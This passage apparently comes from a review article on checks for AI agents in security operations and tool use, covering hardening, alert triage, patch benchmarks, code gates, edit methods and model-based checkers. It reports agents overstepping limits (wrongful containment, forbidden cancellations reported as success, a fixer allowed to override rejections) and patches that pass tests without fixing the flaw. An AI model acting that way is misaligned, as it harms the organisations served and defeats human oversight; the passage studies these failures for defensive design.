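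The best evidence for dismissal is a separate test of 18 pairs with Kimi-K2.6 and twice the usual time. With real responses, 16 of the 18 reports confirmed an SQL injection flaw. With altered responses, none did; 14 omitted, rejected or downgraded the finding, and 4 were ambiguous. Some of the 14 may not have been mistakes, because the published count doesn't separate reports that called the flaw unproven, which would be accurate given what the agent had seen, from reports that wrongly declared the shop safe.

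### Can a standard security setting break a service?

Defenders also work from general rules. They harden a server by changing its settings to give attackers fewer openings, often following a standard list of rules. The unstated precondition of each rule is that nothing the organisation needs depends on the old setting. Suppose a rule requires the online shop's servers to refuse an outdated encryption protocol, but the warehouse's software supports no other. If an agent applies the rule, the warehouse stops receiving orders, even though the next security scan shows an improvement. Checking the connection logs first would probably have shown that the warehouse still used the old protocol.

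*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies hardening rules from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. One agent sorts the findings of a security scan, and a second proposes fixes. A reviewer then judges each plan, and a quality-check agent looks for harm to the whole system. Ordinary code excludes rules about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting.

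These safeguards would probably not protect the warehouse. The reviewer's prompt describes the finding and the proposed fix, but not the other software that depends on the machine. The quality-check prompt covers whether critical services such as remote login and the firewall are still running, which they would be. Hamara and colleagues propose, as future work, reviewers that take the machine's own software into account.

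Of the six models tested, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did best, fixing 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the largest test machine. On the smallest, it fixed 4 of 13. A finding counts as fixed if a repeat scan passes, so a change that broke another program could still count as a success. Hamara and colleagues do not report how many bad plans the two checks caught, or whether any service stopped working.

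According to the paper, both checks must approve a plan before the system carries it out. But the published prompt tells the agent that makes the fixes to proceed with its best plan after three rejections. If the software follows this prompt, the reviewer can delay a harmful change but not block it.

### Do agents check before dismissing an alert or containing an attack?

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records before dismissing it or passing it to a person. Agents missed 40.4 to 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising their reasoning they used.

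The agents often took a lack of evidence to mean that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result doesn't show that an alert is harmless, because the agent may have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

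In the researchers' own system, AIDA, a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third judges the dispute. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and raised about 12 false alarms. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The test is therefore good evidence that the five common approaches fail, but weak evidence that AIDA would work on a more varied mix of alerts.

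Mistaken containment can do more immediate damage than wrongly dismissing an alert, because it involves isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models, all now outdated, on 40 simulated incidents each. Some of the evidence included text written to manipulate the agent.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Incidents with a wrong containment |
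|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 37.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 39.2% | 45.0% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained something harmless as well. Sonnet looks the most careful mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. When it did act, it wrongly contained something in 72% of incidents, compared with 70 to 83% for the others. In practice, a person might stop some of these actions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that defensive agents need human approval more often than offensive ones.

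### Does a patch fix the flaw or only the crash?

A patch can also rest on an unchecked assumption, such as that the fault is where the program crashed. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler prepared certain function calls wrongly, but the crash came later, in the part that runs the compiled program. An agent added a check there, which stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still trigger the flaw.

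In 92 tasks on an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64% of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex changed one of the named functions anyway and passed the benchmark's test.

PatchBench consists of 213 tasks chosen because the right fix lies outside those functions. Its top three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. When Shen and colleagues added other inputs that trigger the same flaw, the pass rates fell to 75–82%. They fell to about half when the program also had to keep working correctly on harmless inputs. Like the hardening rule that cut off the warehouse, a patch that fails this last check removes a danger but breaks something people need.

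These percentages depend heavily on the test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that the choice of agent, test framework and dataset can substantially change the reported quality of patches. Much of the work also remains after a patch passes such a test. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the main expense of a repair is usually working out what else the patch will affect, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to install it, rather than writing it. It presents this as a claim for others to test, and notes that predicting a patch's side effects gets far less research attention than writing patches.

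## Which preconditions can ordinary code check?

A few lines of ordinary code could prevent some of the mistakes described so far. For example, before an agent restarts db-2, a program can query the server's role and block the restart if it is "primary". The check runs every time, regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

Such a gate is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function:

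$$g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{current state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The harness runs this function before each write. The function only reads and doesn't call a language model. If it rejects the write, the agent receives the reason, such as "db-2 is the primary", instead of the tool's result and can make a new plan.

Someone also has to decide whether a call goes through when the gate's own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues let it through, so that a bug can't cause a false block. For a database restart, refusing the call seems safer.

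### Loud and silent failures

If an agent types the name of a program that isn't installed, the shell returns an error and nothing changes. This is a loud failure, and the agent can usually correct it. In a silent failure, the command changes the wrong thing and reports success, as when the restart command accepts the name of the primary. The agent then has no reason to try again or to warn anyone.

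*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested checks against both kinds of failure, using shell commands and file edits. The study defined the correct result of each action in advance, so an edit in the wrong place counted as a silent failure even if it raised no error.

### Shell commands

The first test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools installed on a Linux machine. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a collection of command examples written by people. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by breaking commands in four ways: bad syntax, a nonexistent program, an invalid long option (such as `--colr`) and an invalid short one (such as `-q`). Three checks looked for these errors:

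| Check | What it tests | Errors of this kind caught |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The shell can parse the command, which it does without running it | 100% |
| Program | A program with that name is installed | 100% |
| Options | The tool's help text or manual lists each option | 91.6% |

Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two alone caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the options check, which sometimes failed to find a real option in the help text. For example, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a program that extracts options from the help text may miss it. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two checks should block a command and the options check should only give a warning.

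The detection rates are weak evidence of how well the gate catches real mistakes. Half of the broken commands had a syntax or program error, and the study confirmed those errors with the same two tests that the gate uses, so the gate was bound to catch them. The invalid options were likewise missing from the help text, which the gate checks. The false alarm rate is more informative because it comes from commands that people wrote.

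Invalid commands also made up 80% of the test, which is probably far more than an agent produces. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in 1,000 commands the gate would catch about 48 of the 50 invalid ones but also flag 95 of the 950 valid ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be false. Althoubi tested the gate on 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, but all were valid, so they can't show how many real errors the gate would catch.

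### Edits that land in the wrong place

A coding agent reads a file and sends an edit to a program that applies it. If the file changes after the agent reads it, the edit may no longer fit. In this invented example, an agent sends an edit to raise `replica_timeout` from 30 to 60 in a Python settings file. Before the edit arrives, someone adds a line for the port.

| Line | What the agent read | After the colleague's change | After "replace line 12" |
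|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | `max_connections = 300` | `port = 5432` | `port = 5432` |
| 12 | `replica_timeout = 30` | `max_connections = 300` | `replica_timeout = 60` |
| 13 | `log_level = "info"` | `replica_timeout = 30` | `replica_timeout = 30` |
| 14 | | `log_level = "info"` | `log_level = "info"` |

The editing program reports success, but the edit deletes the connection limit and fails to change the timeout. The timeout is still 30 because Python uses the later of its two values.

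Suppose the agent had instead asked to replace the text `replica_timeout = 30`. The program would have found it on line 13 and changed the right line. If the colleague had changed the timeout to 45, the quoted text would no longer be in the file, and the edit would have failed with an error. Quoting the text thus lets the program check a precondition, that the code to be replaced is still there.

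Althoubi compared these methods on 640 edits to 224 Python files. Before each edit, the test changed the file's indentation or added or removed lines above the target. Althoubi tested each method on the changes that could affect it.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
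| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function to replace changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files had several functions with the same name.

Quoting code is safe only if the editing program refuses to make the edit when it finds several matches. When it took the first match instead, edits with exact quotations failed silently 2.0% of the time. Approximate matching was much riskier for edits with several parts, failing silently 39.3% of the time, because each part quoted less code.

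Althoubi's own program, Robust-Apply, refuses when it is unsure:

1. If the quoted passage is too short, it refuses.
2. If exactly one place matches, either exactly or apart from spacing, it makes the edit there.
3. Otherwise, it scores the similarity of the two best approximate matches. It makes the edit only if the best scores at least 0.90 and leads the other by at least 0.20.
4. In all other cases, it refuses and reports the problem.

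Scores of 0.95 and 0.60 would therefore lead to an edit, while 0.95 and 0.85 would lead to a refusal. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. An agent can reread the file after a refusal, though the study didn't measure how often this leads to a correct edit.

Some coding tools already include similar checks. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post, describes an editor that rejects a change if the agent hasn't read the file or if the file has changed since the agent read it. Another tool, described in *hashline edit*, keeps line numbers but adds a two-character code computed from each line's content, and rejects the edit if the code no longer matches. Each character is one of 16, so there are 256 possible codes. If lines are spread evenly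 among them, a different line would match by accident about once in 256 times.

### When a tool permits what the policy forbids

The checks so far establish that a command or edit can work as written, but an action that works can still break a rule. In the airline part of τ²-bench, for example, the cancellation tool checks little more than whether the reservation exists. Only the agent's instructions contain the policy that limits cancellation to certain cases, such as within 24 hours of booking. If the agent overlooks this policy, the tool cancels the reservation and reports success. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way, though it is now a very old model.

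Gates built from four of the policy's rules compare each proposed write with the airline's database. A rejection counted as correct if the task's reference solution did not include the rejected write.

| The gate rejects | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an ineligible reservation | 161 | 161 |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Mispricing or removing bags | 42 | 2 |
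| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, which shows that a deterministic rule can reliably repeat the same mistake. The second gate's 20 "false" rejections were less clearly wrong. The reference solution made the writes it blocked, but the agent had not read the record first, so without the gate those writes might have been near misses.

With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. GPT-5.2, a later but also outdated model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is less certain because the researchers didn't repeat the test.

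The gates helped most on tasks where they rejected something, which accounted for 25 of GPT-4o mini's 31 additional successes. In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate relied on the database, so the false information didn't affect its decision. In another task, the agent kept proposing forbidden writes and failed all five times.

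When Reddy and colleagues removed the cancellation gate from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but these results make it hard to say how much each gate contributed.

A rejection also gives the agent a second chance, which might help even if the gate's decision is arbitrary. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this on the same airline tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded 50.0% of the time without a gate, 68.0% with code checks, and 50.0% when the harness sent back every write once without checking it, so what the code checked evidently mattered for this model. But for gpt-oss-120b, sending writes back at random helped as much as the full gate.

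Gates add little if the tool already enforces the rules. The retail tools in τ²-bench reject many forbidden calls, and Reddy and colleagues found that adding gates there had no benefit. An organisation that controls its tools can therefore put the rule in the tool. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a harness that blocked all writes until the agent had logged a check of the customer's identity. The violation rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 0.0%, as the design guaranteed. However, the rule only ensures that the agent logged a check first, so a careless check could satisfy it.

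### Turning a policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to draft rules from written policies and ordinary code to check the drafts for faults. The code found that 37% of 79 draft airline rules and 13% of 53 draft retail rules could not work as written. One retail rule, drafted from an instruction to authenticate the customer first, blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never begin.

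Another draft rule passed these checks but reversed the policy. A telecom company's agents must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the rule prohibited payment requests for overdue bills. The researchers found the error by replaying the rule over runs recorded without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

With the finished rules, an agent running on the small open model gemma-4-26B broke the policy much less often. The share of its airline writes that violated a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, although it also made only a third as many writes. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with almost no change in the number of writes. The average success rate did not change significantly in either domain.

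The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy. The agent must get the customer's confirmation before making a change, but the policy can be read as allowing one "yes" to cover several announced changes. On that reading, the rate without the gate was 36.8%. Anyone who writes a gate has to settle this question in advance, although a person applying the policy could leave it open until it matters.

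Comparing the gate with a second set of rules won't reveal a mistake they share. The airline policy doesn't let customers change basic economy flights, but it lets them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. The generated rule blocked both, and so did the hand-written rule used to evaluate it. Yu and colleagues found the false blocks only when they had a language model review the rejected calls and checked its objections against the records.

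### What written rules leave out

A gate tests only the conditions someone has written down, and the qualification problem means that no list of them is complete. Althoubi's checks, for example, would not stop the restart of db-2, the primary, because the command uses a real program, correct syntax and valid options.

A valid and permitted action can still be wrong for the user. If a customer asks for a flight on Friday and the agent books one on Saturday, the booking may satisfy every rule in the policy. *Think Before You Act* describes a gate that combines code checks with questions for a model, both derived from the policy. Of 101 incorrect writes in a development set, 42 failed none of the questions, because they covered the policy rather than the user's request.

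Some conditions are written down but hard to express in code. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, list 43 rules from the airline policy and the evidence needed to check each one:

| Evidence needed | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed call alone | 14 | A reservation has at most five passengers |
| A stored record | 10 | The customer may not change a basic economy flight |
| The conversation, sometimes with a record | 19 | The customer has confirmed the details |

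Code with access to the database could check 24 of the 43 rules fairly directly. The other 19 depend on what the customer and agent said, and people can say the same thing in many ways.

### A language model as the checker

PolicyGuard gives this task to a language model, which reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool before each write. It then approves the call or blocks it and explains what the agent should do next. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, whose generated code can look up records but can't read the conversation. The table shows the percentage of 50 airline tasks that each agent solved in all four runs. PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

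| Model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard blocked 71 to 79% of attempted writes, including many that the tasks required, and made two of the three agents less reliable. PolicyGuard improved all three, but it made mistakes that simple code would avoid.

In one case, the agent said that a gift card with a balance of $200 would cover a fare difference of $192. PolicyGuard accepted this and approved the payment, but the airline's system returned an error saying that the balance was too low. In another, PolicyGuard accepted the agent's claim that flight HAT352 was available on the requested date, and the system returned an error saying that the flight did not exist. Neither call changed the database, but a tool without those checks might have carried them out. PolicyGuard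 was supposed to check the agent, but it relied on the agent's unsupported statements when looking up the balance or the flight would have settled each case.

PolicyGuard also blocked valid requests because it applied its checklist too literally. One customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", but the checker rejected this because it was not the single word "yes". Another customer had already declined insurance, but the checker required the agent to offer it again with its cost and benefits. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved both tasks in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but with it solved the first task once and the second twice.

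The checklist partly caused the insurance error. A language model had generated it, and Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy and found that it turned some descriptions of the insurance into things the agent had to say. It also allowed some customers three free bags instead of four and omitted one rule. PolicyGuard's model also had the original policy but did not always use it to correct the checklist.

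The gate in *Think Before You Act* uses code to check dates, amounts and other facts in records, and a model to answer narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. In a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 57.1% with the model's answers alone, 68.0% with code alone and 72.0% with both. Adding the model's answers to the code gained only two tasks, so most of the measured benefit came from the code.

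## Can agents be made to inspect the system first?

PolicyGuard sometimes accepted the agent's claims without checking them. Fixed-rule gates do check the facts, but only for conditions that someone has already coded. Several newer designs try to check facts without needing every condition coded in advance, by having a model work out what a particular action depends on and compare that with evidence from the system.

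### What did agents know when their writes failed?

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs to see whether the agent already had the information it needed. They took 30 failures from each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email and a shop, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, now an old model, and used ReAct, the standard loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result.

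| Cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Other, such as faulty logic | 9 | 2 |

On AppWorld, making the agent read more would therefore address only about a third of the failures. In another third, the agent had already read the fact it needed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts they read many steps earlier, or facts buried among irrelevant fields in a long response.

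Claude Opus 4.6 picked the main cause of each AppWorld failure, so those labels are one model's judgment. The ALFWorld labels come from a simple script and are less convincing. The script counts a failure as overlooked information if the agent saw the right object but never picked it up, or picked it up but never cleaned, heated or delivered it as required. That would include an agent that found the object just before its steps ran out.

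Jiang and colleagues identify two habits in failures that involve missing information. The agent may assume what a resource contains. For example, it finds the right note but guesses its format and writes code to process it without opening it. Or the agent may use only the tools it already knows. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from every app, deleted it from a single app and never checked whether the others stored it.

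### Checking each write when the agent proposes it

ACCORD, the system that Jiang and colleagues built in response, adds a second agent, called the grounding agent. In their opening example, a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items. The check works as follows:

1. The main agent proposes to order everything in the cart. The harness recognises this as a write from the app's technical description and holds it.
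2. The grounding agent receives the task, the trajectory and the proposed order. It first looks for the facts it needs in the trajectory.
3. It makes read-only calls for anything missing, such as the contents of the cart.
4. It approves or rejects the order. After a rejection, the main agent gets the evidence and proposes a new action, such as ordering only the items on the list.

The main agent also gets two extra instructions, to explore the system before starting and to inspect actual contents instead of guessing.

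The check is lenient in two ways. Its prompt tells the grounding agent to approve a write if it still can't tell whether the write is correct, whereas KUPAS MASTER blocks an action when it is unknown whether a mandatory condition holds. The harness also limits the number of rejections in a run, and once that limit is reached, it carries out even the writes that the grounding agent rejects.

The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the system.

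| Version | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Instruction to explore first | 61.9 | Not tested |
| Instruction to inspect contents | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Both instructions and the grounding agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

On the challenge tasks, the instructions account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, which doesn't fit Jiang and colleagues' description of the grounding agent as the central part and the instructions as support. On the normal tasks, the instructions account for 8.3 of the 14.3 points gained. No version had the grounding agent without the instructions, so the agent might have achieved more on its own than the last row suggests.

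Extra model calls alone do not explain the gain. In another comparison, the agent reviewed and refined each proposed write without consulting the apps, and its success rate fell to 60.1% on the normal tasks and 40.1% on the challenge tasks. The review was meant to catch false assumptions about the apps, but Jiang and colleagues found that the agent often rejected actions because of such assumptions.

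The instructions succeeded in AppWorld, where the agent could usually find the relevant record by looking. SafeActBench tested a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety, in a setting where the decisive record was unavailable and the agent had to hold back. The warning made no clear difference. It may be easier to prompt an agent to look than to stop, although prompts that ask a coding agent to reproduce a bug first had mixed results.

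ACCORD also helped stronger models. On the challenge tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 73.4% to 84.2% and that of the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 63.1% to 69.8%. Both models are outdated, and the study did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the checking for either one.

The ALFWorld experiments used a simpler version, in which the grounding agent gives no verdict. Before each action, it writes a report of the current state, covering the main agent's location, what the main agent is carrying and which places it has not visited. The main agent then chooses its action again. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the number of completed tasks from 77 to 85 out of 109. The report most directly addresses overlooked information, since much of it repeats what the main agent has already seen.

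### Making a missing precondition the next goal

STRIPS turned an unmet precondition into a subgoal. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a language model. Its harness keeps a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the agent's current goal at the top.

A model call checks the goal on top of the stack when that goal becomes active, after an error and after a significant change in the system. The call receives the task, the goal, the latest observation and the history. It returns whether the goal still serves the task and whether the goal's status is ready, blocked or unknown. If the goal is blocked and the model can name a concrete prerequisite, the harness puts that prerequisite on top of the stack. If the goal no longer serves the task, the harness removes it and returns to the goal below.

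In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle the bill for a shared dinner through Venmo. Its first call to the phone app failed because it had not logged in. The check identified login as the missing prerequisite, so the agent logged in before trying again and passed all 10 of the task's tests. ReAct kept making unauthorised calls and badly formed login attempts until it ran out of steps, and it passed only one of the tests.

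If the same goal fails twice in a row, another model call diagnoses the cause. It can add a prerequisite, allow another try or send the agent back to an earlier goal. Going back changes only the plan and doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as payments.

The table shows success rates with ReAct and with the Verify-Backtrack Loop. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of school science experiments. GPT-4o is very old, and the other two models are also outdated.

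| Model | AppWorld normal | AppWorld challenge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3% → 35.7% | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 50.0% | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% → 66.1% | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

The largest gains on AppWorld went to the smallest model. GPT-4o's gain on the normal tasks amounts to two tasks out of 168.

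Liu and colleagues also removed the readiness check and the diagnosis one at a time. Without the readiness check, success fell by 0.6 to 11.2 points, depending on the model and benchmark. But the check also runs after errors, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of checking before an action. With Qwen on the normal AppWorld tasks, removing either part reduced an 18-point gain by only about one point, so each part apparently compensated for most of the other's absence there.

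With one part of the system removed, 11 of the 24 results were below those of plain ReAct. These versions still made extra model calls, so extra calls alone do not guarantee an improvement. However, no comparison gave ReAct the same amount of computation to use in a simpler way, and the full system used about twice as many tokens as ReAct on the challenge tasks with Qwen.

The readiness check uses only what the agent has already seen, and if it returns "unknown", the agent goes ahead. That works when a login is missing, because the app returns an error and nothing changes. But restarting db-2 while it is the primary returns no error, so nothing would prompt another check.

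Even reading db-2's role correctly might not be enough. If the model judged that restarting db-2 no longer serves the task, the harness would drop the restart. But if the model judged that the restart was blocked because db-2 must be a replica first, the harness could make demoting the live primary the agent's next goal.

### Probing before the run begins

*Towards Hyper Agents* describes the openJiuwen harness, which runs the check at the start instead. The harness operates desktop applications through the screen and command line. Before the main agent starts, it records the installed software, open windows, files and date. A separate agent, called the gate, then makes up to 20 model calls to investigate the task. The gate loads skills for the relevant applications and inspects the files, settings and programs mentioned in the task.

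The gate returns its findings, quotations from the skills, and a verdict on whether the task is feasible. The harness expands each quoted rule to its full paragraph so the rule keeps its condition, as in the earlier image-editing example. It drops any quotation it can't find in the skill, so the gate can't pass on an invented rule.

An "infeasible" verdict ends the task only if the gate supplies findings and a reason. The harness checks that both are present but not that they are right. Any other result goes to the main agent as a briefing, which the harness repeats at the end of the model's input before every call. Repeating the briefing may avoid a weakness in ACCORD's instruction to explore first, which did not help on its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later steps had buried what the agent learned at the start by the time it made the write.

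Repeating the findings can also keep outdated ones in the briefing. If the gate recorded that db-2 was a replica and the failover happened ten minutes later, the briefing would still list db-2 as a replica. The harness rechecks before each click or keystroke that it can bring the intended window to the front, but it doesn't recheck the facts in the briefing.

On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, the full harness scored 93.5% with Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. According to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, removing the gate, the preloaded skills and the initial record of the machine together reduced the number of tasks completed from 50 to 47 on a subset of 50. Each version ran only once, and differences of one or two tasks are within normal variation between runs.

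In one of the three tasks lost without the gate, the agent found no installed software for reading a raw camera image and wrongly gave up. In the other two, it missed a convention stated in the skills, such as that "the current directory" meant the one open in the terminal. The agent still recognised all 14 infeasible tasks in the subset without the gate. Most of the gate's small gain therefore seems to have come from supplying written rules, and there is little evidence that inspecting the machine helped.

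The inspection itself could also do harm. The harness limits the gate to read-only tools, except for a command line, where the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to keep it read-only. A command meant only to inspect the system could then destroy data, as in InfraBench's database task.

### Comparing the screen with a stored program

An agent that has done a task before may not need a model to plan it again. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a small program. A language model writes the program from the trajectory, pairing each action with something that should be on the screen beforehand. On later runs, the harness performs an action only if the live screen matches. If it doesn't, the full agent takes over from that point.

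Part of a program for adding a phone contact looks like this:

| Expected state | What must be on the screen | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | The button for a new contact | Tap the button |
| Form open | The "First name" field | Type the first name |
| First name entered | The "Last name" field | Type the last name |
| Last name entered | The "Phone" field | Type the number |

The third check tests less than its label implies, because the "Last name" field can be visible whether or not the first name has been entered. The check could therefore pass on an empty form. In one test, a stored program for this task went through every step and pressed Save but created no contact.

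Li measured the effect of the screen checks on 15 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Over three pairs of runs, the system solved an average of 11.67 tasks with the checks and 11.0 without them. The checks did better in two pairs and tied in the third, which is too little evidence to rule out chance. Li attributes the small difference to the screen rarely changing unexpectedly in these short tasks. The test therefore provides little evidence about systems that do change between runs.

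A separate check before storing a program had a larger effect. The harness resets the environment, runs the new program from the beginning, and keeps it only if the benchmark's evaluator confirms success. With this check, the agent solved 1.2 more AndroidWorld tasks on the second attempt than on the first. Without it, the agent solved 1.4 fewer, because it reused faulty programs. The check shows only that a program worked once from a clean start, so the program may still not apply when the agent reuses it. The check is also hard to use outside a benchmark, because running a program again could send a second email or make a second payment.

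Even when the screen check stops a wrong program, the agent may still fail the task. Li built a store of programs from six desktop tasks and used it on 30 others. The search sometimes chose a program because of shared words, such as a Chrome program for a task in Thunderbird, an email application. The replay failed because the expected elements were missing, but by then it had used up time that the full agent needed. Average success was 55.6%, compared with about 67% in a single run without stored programs.

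### Asking a model whether the action should run now

A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, can check a screen for more than whether a particular button is present. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to guard programs for recurring desktop work. For example, if a cookie notice covered the page when a program tried to click on an email field, the click would have no effect, and every later step would operate on the wrong page.

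Before each step that changes something, the model receives the task, the line of code, an explanation of the step, the current screen and a list of completed steps. Following a fixed set of criteria, it answers "yes" if the action should run now or "no" if it shouldn't. The harness uses the probabilities behind the answer instead of just the answer itself:

$$p_{\text{no}} = \frac{P(\text{no})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

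Each term is the total probability of the word's variants, such as "no" and "No", among the model's 20 most likely outputs. If the totals are 0.64 for "no" and 0.16 for "yes", then *p*<sub>no</sub> is 0.80. The harness blocks the action if *p*<sub>no</sub> reaches a threshold θ. It then hands the task to an agent or a person, or has the program repaired.

To set the threshold, Suh and colleagues first run the check on recorded attempts without blocking anything. They then choose the lowest threshold that keeps wrong blocks within a limit ε:

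$$\theta^* = \min\{\theta : \text{wrong-block rate}(\theta) \leq \varepsilon\}$$

A lower threshold would catch more bad actions but interrupt more correct runs.

They tested two models as the checker, with a threshold of 0.78. To produce bad actions, they ran correct programs from altered starting states, such as a document being closed or a dialog being in the way. This yielded 24 actions that the checker should have blocked.

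| Checker | Correct runs with a wrong block | Bad actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 |

The better detector was also more disruptive. Suh and colleagues do not report how either checker affected the number of tasks completed.

The test may also overstate how well the checkers work, because two of their reasons for blocking an action are close to the situations in the test. The researchers added these reasons, which cover applications that are closed or not in front and windows behind a dialog, after an earlier set of criteria missed some bad actions on altered starting states.

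The checker also depends heavily on the explanations. Closing an application can look like a mistake unless the checker is told that a later step will edit the application's file. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the guarded steps had no useful comment, so the researchers had another model write comments stating each step's purpose. If a comment is wrong, the checker may approve a bad action because the stated purpose is plausible.

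### How do the designs compare?

The gains below come from different models and tasks, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | When the check happens | Who supplies the preconditions | Evidence | After a failed check | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | Before each write | A model, for that write | The trajectory and new reads | The agent gets the evidence and proposes again | AppWorld with GPT-5-mini: 14.3 and 20.6 points, of which the grounding agent added 6.0 and 2.2 |
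| Verify-Backtrack Loop | When a goal becomes active, after errors and after significant changes | A model, for the current goal | What the agent has already seen | The agent works on the missing precondition or returns to an earlier goal | AppWorld: 1.2 to 22.1 points; removing the readiness check cost 0.6 to 7.4 |
| openJiuwen gate | Once, before the run | Authors of the skills, and a model | Read-only probes of the machine | The task ends, or the main agent gets a warning | OSWorld-Verified: 3 of 50 tasks, including the effect of preloaded skills |
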